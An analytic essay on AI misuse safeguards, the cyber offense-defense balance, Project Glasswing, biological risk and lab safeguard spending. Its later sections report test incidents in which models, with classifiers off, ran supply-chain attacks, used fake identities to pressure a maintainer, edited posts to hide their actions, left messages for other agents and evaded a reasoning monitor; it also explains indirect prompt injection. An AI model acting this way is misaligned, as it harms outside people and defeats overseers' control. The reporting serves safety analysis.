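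Fraud and spam are more like property crime in Bogotá. The motive lasts, the next model can write a friendly email nearly as well, and models have little basis for refusing a request that looks honest, so most of these criminals will switch to another model. Account bans and identity checks may still deter some of the laziest, as extra security does with casual shoplifters, and may slow the rest while they set up again.

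Like the IRA, ransomware gangs and state hackers plan for months and share tools, and they can run a strong model where nobody is watching. Small obstacles on closed models will not deter them for long, except while those models can do something that no open-weight model can. While that gap lasts, strict identity checks offer more protection than refusals, because these groups have the patience to find a wording that gets past them.

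Biological weapons don't fit either pattern neatly. Attempts take long planning, so they are rarely impulsive, and a committed group will look for an unguarded model. But the attacker still needs materials and laboratory practice, which nobody can download. A supplier who notices an odd order may stop an attacker whom a chatbot's refusal would only have delayed, and can notice it even if the attacker used an unguarded model.

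## Whether attack or defence gains more when everyone has the model

If every outside defence worked as well as an alert chemical supplier, developers could give everyone the strongest models, and safeguards would have little to prevent. Saxe's case for wide access depends on something close to this, since he hopes defenders will gain more than attackers from a tool both can use. Scholars of war have argued about the same question for decades, mostly about armies and forts.

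### What it costs to attack and to defend

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked why countries that only want to be safe still get into arms races. When one country arms itself, its neighbours can't be sure that it only wants to defend itself, so they arm too. Jervis argued that this is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because each country then has more to fear and more reason to strike first. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain that Jervis described ease of attack in two ways: how far money goes when spent on attack rather than defence, and how much a country gains by moving first.

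Most later writers kept only the comparison of spending and expressed it as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the offense-defense balance is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage. The gain from moving first still matters in cybersecurity, because whoever finds a software flaw first can fix it or exploit it.

Rebecca Slayton objected in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that no single ratio can describe all of cyberspace. She argued that the cost of an operation depends mainly on the skill of the organisation carrying it out, so the balance must be assessed for a particular attacker and defender. In her view, attackers had done well mostly because defenders managed their systems badly and attackers often had simpler goals. Her main case was Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. She concluded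 that it had very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders.

Her objection still applies when everyone has the same model, because some can use it better than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge" organisations that rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. A well-equipped company may use AI to prove mathematically that its programs behave as intended, while a trailing-edge hospital may have no one to install last month's updates. The same model could therefore make the company safer and the hospital less safe.

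### Why more spending can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance between attack and defence can shift even when both sides increase their spending in proportion, so if $3 million defeats $1 million, $6 million may not defeat $2 million. For example, half a border wall is not much use, because an invader can go round it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value.

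They suggest France's Maginot Line as a real case. France did not extend this line of forts along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been in a better position.

When spending is low, an increase can help the attacker more than the defender, because extra scouts find more of the gaps but a few more guards still can't cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this gap exploitation. Once the defender can cover almost everything, extra spending favours defence, which they call defensive saturation. They find the same shift from attack to defence in a simple model where both sides search software for unknown flaws.

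Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each independently find the same share of them, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker finds | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
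| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |

If both sides go from finding 10% of flaws to finding 50%, the attacker gains. The defender gains from any further improvement they both make. But an attacker who needs only one flaw will probably have one until the defender has found nearly all of them.

People who run the same model are likely to find many of the same flaws, so a defender who searches first can leave a later attacker with fewer than the table shows. But the example assumes instant repairs and no new flaws, while real repairs take time and programmers keep adding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect this pattern in every kind of conflict. They doubt it applies to missile defence, but think it may apply to defence against drone swarms.

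### When publishing knowledge helps attackers more

A developer that publishes a model's weights helps both attackers and defenders, as a scientist does by publishing a discovery. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and on whether people outside the scientific community would have made the discovery anyway.

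Software security is a case that favours defenders. Criminals may already know about a flaw, and once the supplier knows too, it can send every customer a corrected version. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that publishing software flaws often favours defence, but warn AI researchers against assuming the same about their own work. AI researchers had borrowed much of their thinking from computer security, where a fix usually exists. No comparable fix exists for people's tendency to trust a familiar voice on the telephone, so publishing a method for cloning voices probably helps fraudsters more than their victims.

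The paper is about research, but its reasoning also applies to model weights. Publishing weights does less damage if attackers would soon have got an equally capable model from someone else, and more if defenders have no way to respond.

### The dispute over cybersecurity

People who study AI and hacking disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects nine arguments for each side. According to the report, scholars had reached no consensus even before AI, though they leaned towards thinking that attackers had the advantage.

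In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) argued that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers. Security programs had used machine learning for years to spot suspicious files and respond to attacks immediately. By 2018, up to 94% of the malware that defenders found could change its own code to avoid recognition, so checking files against a list of known malware was no longer enough.

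Withers gives three reasons why this might change. One is that the most capable AI has become expensive to run, so a defender may not be able to afford to check every system with it, while an attacker can pay for a thorough search of just one. This worry is more serious for a company with thousands of differently configured servers than for a software supplier, which can check its program once for all its customers.

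Withers also expects AI to automate whole attacks. Sophisticated attacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which he thinks helps explain why hacking played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Automation would make hacking more useful in war and make it harder for people to intervene before a conflict escalated.

The remaining reason is that AI's unreliability harms attackers less than defenders. A criminal whose agent crashes a victim's server can try another victim, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down its own network has caused the kind of disruption it was trying to prevent. Still, Withers thinks decisions about research and release can shift the balance.

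In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a July draft, Rescorla (2026) judges that attackers already have the advantage and may keep it for some time. His main reason is that attackers have similar tools to defenders, will probably find the same flaws, and can often use them before defenders have installed a fix. He expects this to be common because so much software has never been thoroughly checked.

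Bobby Holley of Mozilla has made the opposite case. After Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, he argued that a program has only a finite number of defects, so defenders can eventually remove them. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the long run, but he thinks Firefox is a poor example of the near future because Mozilla had the model before the public did.

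That exception is a good argument for restricting strong models at first, although Rescorla doesn't use it that way. He thinks safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective but cannot stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open-weight models. But if defenders do well when they get a model first, a safeguard that preserves their lead is worth something even if it eventually fails.

Rescorla is more hopeful about rewriting old programs. Many flaws come from languages such as C, which let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but rewriting a large program used to cost too much. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite it in Rust in less than two weeks. Rescorla warns that people can't easily review so much new AI-written code, so it is unclear how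 much safer such rewrites are.

### What defenders own

Defenders' best advantage is that they own the code and the computers. A company can run a model on its private code, which an attacker usually can't see, and can check a new program before releasing it. It can also record what happens on its network and disconnect a machine that behaves oddly. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will give attackers opportunities in the short term but favour defenders in the long term, partly because defenders are better placed to detect attacks.

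Some evidence suggests that defenders fix flaws faster when they own the code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for checking code, companies used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. Fixes to open-source software usually have to go through volunteer maintainers, who may have other jobs.

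The defenders' advantage is weaker when one defender owns the code and another owns the computers. A hospital owns its computers but cannot correct the code of its patient-record system. The supplier can correct the code but often can't make the hospital install the new version. Attackers can also read open-source code as easily as defenders can.

The balance between attack and defence may differ between finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Epoch AI concluded in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks, but was unsure how much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but much of the increase could have come from spending on searches by Anthropic and others.

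Attackers need to find a flaw and build an attack that exploits it, while a defender can often fix a flaw without building an attack. A safeguard that blocks attack-building but allows flaw-finding should therefore hinder defenders less than attackers. It would still hinder defenders somewhat, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves the people who fix software from investigating false alarms.

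### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Anthropic (2026) announced it on April 7 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at first. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

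In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which helps run a large part of the web, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks released a security update with more than five times as many fixes as usual. Nobody outside the project can say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have fixed, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it.

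Anthropic separately searched open-source software, where progress is easier to follow. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes some of the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November 2.

| Open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
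| Reported flaws that maintainers are known to have fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. A published fix also protects only the people who install it. Some of the reports are probably mistaken. Security firms confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

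Critics have cited a lower figure of 217 fixes, which comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and was repeated in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the difference to two counts that Anthropic publishes. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in its public list, while the 629 include every fix it knows maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number measures repairs better, but even by that count, nearly nine in ten reported flaws had no known fix.

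According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry is marked as a duplicate when two of Anthropic's own findings turn out to be the same flaw. The more than 1,600 duplicates therefore show that the early totals were too high. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also cites these duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but the label doesn't show that.

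VulnCheck's complaint about overworked maintainers is stronger. Anthropic itself reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more time to design fixes. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being security flaws. Cornelißen reports that since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves work but lets attackers read the reports, and Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks had both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

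In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that so few flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy makes its claims hard to check. It has since published a coded fingerprint of each listed finding, so outsiders can later confirm that it did not alter the details.

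Glasswing shows that a strong model doesn't make defenders proportionately safer if people still have to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic responded by shifting some of its support from finding flaws to repairing them, and partners now use the model to draft fixes. Anthropic has also begun to share the model's results more widely than the model itself. Since August, business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code without using it directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This helps defenders who can't get access to the model, and it is much less useful to criminals than the model would be because it only scans a customer's own code.

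### What a few months are worth

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models similar to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, were public.

Another invented example shows how much a lead can achieve. Suppose 10,000 systems share a serious flaw, and their owners repair half of the remaining exposed systems every three months. After *t* months, they have repaired:

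**share repaired = 1 − 2^(−*t*/3)**

If the lag is four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, owners repair about 60% of the systems before attackers can download a model with the ability. If it is seven months, the high end, they repair about 80%. The three extra months halve the number of systems still exposed, from about 4,000 to about 2,000.

Safeguards turn a capability lag into a lead for defenders. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April with no safeguards, attackers would have had it on the first day and the lag would have protected nobody. Keeping the model from the public preserved the lead but excluded most defenders. Releasing a model with refusals, classifiers and monitoring lets many more defenders use it, but some attackers may get past the safeguards and end the lead early.

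Owners also have less time for repairs if nobody has written a fix when the lead begins. If finding the flaw and preparing the fix take two months, a four-month lead leaves two months for repairs and a seven-month lead leaves five. Owners then repair about 37% of the systems with the shorter lead and 69% with the longer one.

How much the three extra months help depends on how fast owners make repairs:

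| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months | Extra systems repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 39 | 1 | 38 |
| Three months | 3,969 | 1,984 | 1,985 |
| One year | 7,937 | 6,674 | 1,263 |
| Five years | 9,548 | 9,223 | 325 |

Delaying attackers longer helps most when repairs happen at a moderate speed. If repairs are very fast, they are almost finished before the extra time begins, and if they are very slow, hardly any get done even with it. A browser that updates itself may need only a few weeks, while an old factory machine may never receive an update. Many business systems probably fall between these, where faster repairs and stronger safeguards both help.

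### How fixes help attackers

Attackers can also learn about flaws from published fixes, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Researchers conventionally wait about 45 days after a fix appears before publishing the details of a flaw, to give users time to update. That wait protects users less when attackers can use a model to work out the details from the fix.

Open-source projects have an additional problem. They usually develop in public, so a fix may appear in a program's development code well before the project releases a new version. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research into such gaps and notes that finding them used to be very hard but is now very easy. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working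 attack. He concludes that keeping flaws secret until an agreed date has become less effective and that projects need to release fixes faster.

Suppose attackers break into 1% of exposed systems a month before the fix comes out and 5% a month afterwards. Across the 10,000 systems, successful attacks would rise from 100 a month to 500. If owners again repair half of the remaining systems every three months, attacks would take seven months to fall back to 100, by which time about 80% of owners would have installed the fix. If safeguards on the most capable models kept the monthly success rate to 2%, attacks would fall back to 100 in three months.

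Withholding the fix would only delay the problem, because attackers with a good model would eventually find the flaw themselves. It is better to install the fix automatically on as many systems as possible as soon as it comes out. Where owners cannot do that, measures that don't depend on a particular fix become more important. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, more than one proof of identity at login, and detailed records of network activity.

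### Adapting while there is time

Bernardi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) offers a general way to think about these measures. Some interventions, including safeguards, change what AI systems can do or who can use them. Adaptation takes the existence and spread of AI abilities as given and changes other parts of society to reduce the harm. People can adapt by making a harmful use less likely, defending against it, or repairing the damage afterwards. For a ransomware attack on a hospital, this could mean prosecuting ransomware gangs, separating the hospital's networks, and keeping backups.

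Bernardi and colleagues argue that developers and governments rely too much on controlling advanced AI and pay too little attention to adaptation. As developing a capable model gets cheaper, more people can do it, and controlling all of them becomes less practical. But the paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls, not a replacement.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, expects dangerous abilities to spread as costs fall. She thinks trying to prevent this indefinitely would require very intrusive controls. But an ability usually appears first in a few expensive models. She calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare.

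Glasswing is close to a practical test of this idea. The partners had less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and in that time they found far more flaws than maintainers could fix. The results suggest that a buffer is most useful when the people making the repairs are ready at the start, since a volunteer who learns in month three that there are forty flaws to fix has already lost most of the time.

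### Why biology is different

Software suppliers can often write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers. Biological defences take much longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, yet most people in the world had not received a dose by the middle of 2021. AI may speed up vaccine design, but researchers must still test the vaccine on people, and factories must still produce it.

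Defenders also can't find and correct every weakness in the human body before an attack. They can prepare for unknown diseases with better indoor air, stocks of protective masks, and early detection of outbreaks, but installing these widely takes years. The five-year row of the repair table reasonably approximates this work. In that row, three more months of delay let defenders protect only about 3% more of the buildings or cities that need these measures.

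This makes shared access more dangerous in biology than in software. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an adequate defence is possible, and the answer is less encouraging for biology. If a model explained how to make a virus more dangerous, attackers and vaccine researchers would receive the same information, but the researchers might need a year or more to develop protection from it. In software, a defender can sometimes act on the same information within the day.

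Delaying attackers' access to an unguarded model can still be valuable, because it shortens the time they have it before defences are ready. Suppose a society needs five years to build good defences, and that until then, widespread access to a capable unguarded model creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people. The chance of at least one such attack in the five years is about 4.9%. If safeguards keep the ability out of attackers' hands for the first six months, it falls to about 4.4%. That reduction of about half a percentage point prevents about 48,000 deaths on average.

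Biological attacks also require materials and laboratory skill. Rescorla expects defence to depend largely on controlling ingredients, detecting attempts to obtain them, and screening requests to make dangerous genetic material.

Some of these controls could start working much sooner than a vaccine. A DNA manufacturer can start checking orders without waiting for a clinical trial, although a buyer may go to a competitor that doesn't check. Work on vaccines, air filters and disease monitoring has to start years before a model can help a novice make a weapon. If governments waited for such a model to appear, as many software companies waited for Mythos Preview, a lead of four to seven months would end before most of the work was done.

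## How laboratories divide their effort, and what the evidence implies

A laboratory a few months ahead of open-weight models can spend money on preserving its lead or on helping defenders use that lead. It also has to fund work that has little to do with the lead, because its own models can do damage that no attacker planned. The table compares five things it can fund.

| Spending | If attackers already have an unguarded equal | If attackers are months behind |
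|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Hinder people who don't know of the equal or can't easily use it | Also keep the newest abilities from most other attackers until the lag ends |
| Protecting weights from theft | Does little to prevent misuse, since the thief could have downloaded a similar model | Stops the lag from ending overnight |
| Monitoring and sharing threat information | Catch attackers who stay on the service anyway | Also catch capable attackers who need the best model |
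| Help for outside defences | Stops some attacks whatever model the attacker uses | Also lets defenders make repairs before the ability spreads |
| The model's own conduct | Prevents as much harm as before | Prevents as much harm as before |

### What the spending costs

Classifiers now add little to the computing a model needs. The first version that Anthropic described publicly, in early 2025, added 23.7%, while a redesign it described in January 2026 added about 1%. In the redesign, a very small program checks every conversation by reading the main model's internal activity, and a larger classifier runs only when the small one finds something suspicious. For a laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on answering requests, the redesign would cut the annual cost of classifiers from $237 million to about $10 million. Fable 5's classifiers have a wider safety margin and may need more computing.

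Scrapping classifiers would therefore free little of the computing budget for outside defences. Laboratories spend more on the researchers who build and test classifiers, and lose more when customers leave after wrongful refusals. Looser classifiers might win some of those customers back, but a company is more likely to keep the extra revenue than to give it to outside defenders such as hospitals.

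All the safeguards on a closed model depend on keeping its weights secure. States are the most likely to succeed in stealing them, and a state would probably keep them to itself. Protecting weights therefore does more to hold back states than novices, unless the thief publishes them.

Monitoring loses much of its value when capable attackers can switch to a model that nobody monitors, as the group that used Claude Code for spying in 2025 could now do. If such attackers leave, the developer may ban fewer accounts and could easily mistake that for a fall in crime.

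Grants to defenders have been small compared with what laboratories spend on models. Anthropic's $100 million for Project Glasswing was in credits, which cost the company less than $100 million if it charges more for computing than it spends on it. At the launch, it also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. In February 2026 OpenAI offered $10 million in credits for defensive work. Governments have given modest sums too. AISI offered up to £200,000 each for projects to make society more resilient to AI and announced 20 winners in April 2025, so that round cost at most £4 million. Its fund for alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, had reached £27 million by February 2026.

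Many open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so cash is often more useful to them than credits. A government, a bank or a charity could pay a PHP developer to write fixes, but only Anthropic can put a classifier on Claude. That is a reason for laboratories to specialise in safeguards and for others to pay for most repairs. But a laboratory knows what its next model can do months before anyone else, so it should at least pay for the work that depends on early warning.

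### When the victim chooses the model

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or piece of code that an AI agent reads, such as an instruction to send the customer database to a certain address. The agent receives its owner's request and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

An attacker with a private, unguarded copy of GLM-5.3 can use it to write hidden instructions, but still has to get the victim's chosen model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, to follow them. If the unguarded model makes those instructions more effective, the victim's model needs stronger resistance to them. Planning for well-equipped attackers is therefore a reason to spend more on that resistance.

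Small improvements in an agent's resistance to planted instructions add up when it meets many of them. If each instruction has an independent 1% chance of working, an agent that meets 100 of them has a 63% chance of obeying at least one. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to about 10%. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 resisted these attacks better than any of its earlier models on an outside benchmark. But Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to help people with misuse and to accept claims of permission that it could not check. One kind of safety can therefore improve while another gets worse.

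Vulnerable users do not choose a model in order to harm themselves. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure is approximate because such conversations are rare and OpenAI's tools for detecting them make mistakes. Better replies from ChatGPT could help many of these people even if no rival chatbot improved.

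### The July 2026 test

Models can also cause harm that nobody asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test from late July 2026 in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and had their cyber classifiers switched off to measure their full ability.

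In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims by corrupting software they all use. The agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project and submitted malicious code to the project. It then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding assistants, to run files it sent them.

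The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The agents had been taking such actions since July 25, but AISI's security staff didn't notice until July 28, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The 21% therefore may not be a good estimate of how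 often Mythos 5 would start such an attack by itself.

Parts of the test encouraged the behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the puzzle within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But the agent also behaved this way in other runs, where it had what it needed.

Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that the model's reasons for thinking so were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. In a separate simulation, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain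 attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI's test is limited evidence of how models behave elsewhere, because AISI had told a model to hack something, removed its classifiers and connected it to the internet. In August AISI itself saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. Other cases suggest that the problem is wider. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent, built with the program OpenClaw, that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the graph-drawing library matplotlib after he rejected its code. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems this year.

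None of these cases depended on which models criminals had. Mythos 5 would have done the same things to the maintainer even if every attacker had owned a copy of GLM-5.3 in July.

### What restrains a model's own conduct

Anthropic investigated four similar incidents in its own tests, which a contractor had mistakenly connected to the internet. In the one that worried it most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. As at AISI, the models ran without their cyber safeguards.

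The company then checked which safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied closely. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that look for dangerous actions by Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because that reasoning led it to classify the whole environment as a simulation.

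A classifier built to stop criminals from hacking with a model can also stop the model from hacking on its own. A laboratory that switched the classifier off because attackers could download GLM-5.3 would lose this second protection. The protection is narrow, since a cyber classifier recognises hacking but would probably let an agent delete a company's only backup by mistake. Security professionals who get looser classifiers also lose some of this protection, so they need to run the model in an isolated network or watch it more closely.

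Better training may also help. In a simulated puzzle solvable only by leaving the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks more alignment training may explain part of the improvement. It admits that 30% is still concerning and that it had not detected the risk of such serious misconduct in its pre-release checks. Anthropic was also judging its own products and classifiers, so the independent investigation it has commissioned from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, will be a better guide.

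Two easier measures would have prevented most of the danger. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, as it had intended. AISI's worst case ended because a maintainer read the code and rejected it, an outside defence that also works against human attackers. But AISI warns that several cases could easily have gone the other way, and a more capable agent might write code that looks harmless to a tired volunteer.

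### Rules for responding to an unguarded rival

The safety policies of the three best-known American developers all take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company lower a safeguard requirement if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

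The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If another developer passed one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate. In a February 2026 rewrite, the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific, stating that whether the company adopts its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

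OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three, but the requirement that its safeguards be more protective than the rival's becomes weak when the rival is an open-weight model. Almost any safeguard is more protective than none, so OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk is stricter, because to satisfy it honestly, OpenAI would need to know how many attackers use the rival model and how much difficulty they have with it, and nobody has measured either.

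Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes OpenAI as planning to go beyond its Preparedness Framework and require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. That requirement concerns the model's own conduct, and a rival's release is no reason to neglect it. The clauses that let a developer relax safeguards after such a release would be safer if they stated this explicitly and applied only to safeguards that the rival model had made redundant.

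### How the assumption can make itself true

A developer that expects its rivals' models to be unguarded has less reason to guard its own. If it then drops its safeguards, rivals that expected it to do so turn out to be right, and they have less reason to keep theirs.

Suppose five companies offer equally good closed models to the 1,000 novices of the earlier example. If all five have safeguards, they prevent 318 attacks, but if even one doesn't, every attacker uses that one. A company that thinks each of the other four has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards should expect all four to keep them 66% of the time, so its own safeguards would prevent about 209 attacks on average. If it thinks each has only a 50% chance, all four will keep them 6% of the time, and the average falls to 20. A company that would pay to prevent 209 attacks but not 20 will drop its safeguards because it has become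 more pessimistic, even though they work as well as before, and its decision will make the others more pessimistic too.

The spiral is weaker if attackers don't all find the weakest model. If 30% of the novices never look beyond the service they already use, a company's safeguards prevent attacks by those who use its service, whatever its rivals do. Being the only careful company is then worthwhile, although the benefit is much smaller than when every company is careful.

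Companies with closed models can also reverse a bad decision. A service that drops its classifiers in March can restore them in April. Grok's safeguards seem to have improved considerably since FAR.AI broke them cheaply. Publishing weights is permanent, so one developer can make a level of ability available without safeguards even if every other developer keeps its models closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers still have no common standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly, and proposes that the degree of openness depend on a rigorous assessment of the risk.

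### Whether restraint only moves customers

People who doubt the value of one company's restraint reply that its customers will go elsewhere. A security company that Fable 5 refuses may buy from a rival with weaker safeguards. The careful developer then loses income that it could have spent on safety research, and use shifts to less careful models. One defender, Hugging Face, turned to GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help it.

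This is a good argument against safeguards that often block honest work, but a much weaker one against safeguards that customers rarely notice. If a classifier adds 1% to computing costs and seldom interrupts a legitimate task, few customers have a reason to leave. When attackers leave, the only drawback is that the developer can no longer watch them.

Better safeguards need not put a company at a lasting disadvantage either, because rivals can copy them. Timm and colleagues have proposed a minimum standard, which is that no technique in a set of well-known jailbreaks should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. They argue that any leading developer could meet it with publicly described methods that several developers already use. If all closed models met it, attackers could no longer look for one that is vulnerable to these jailbreaks, though the models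 would not necessarily be secure against others.

A common test also gives governments and customers something to check. A commentary from CTC at West Point, a counter-terrorism research centre at the US military academy, argues that guardrails are the fairest basis for judging a model. Testers can measure guardrails before each release, but can observe uplift only after the guardrails have failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. On the same benchmark, open-weight models that people had altered to remove refusals had almost no guardrails.

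### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center in October, starts from the assumption that such an attack has happened and works backwards to its likely causes. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Stephen Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Pazzanese that a major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds.

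He thinks people can predict at least two things. The harm will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since developers and government institutes already worry most about these. The attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

The second prediction could be proved wrong only if attackers used a well-guarded closed model. Even then, people might decide afterwards that its safeguards were poor. Classifying each model in advance, for example by whether it met FAR.AI's standard, would make the prediction easier to test.

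The prediction gives a careful laboratory reason to look beyond its own models. If the first disaster is likely to involve another developer's model, stronger safeguards on Claude may not prevent it. Suppose the easier model in the novices' example, which took 100 hours, is a rival's weakly guarded service. If the rival copies enough of the careful laboratory's methods to raise that time to 120 hours, successful attacks fall from 135 to 91. The careful laboratory could therefore save more people by publishing its methods than by perfecting them in private.

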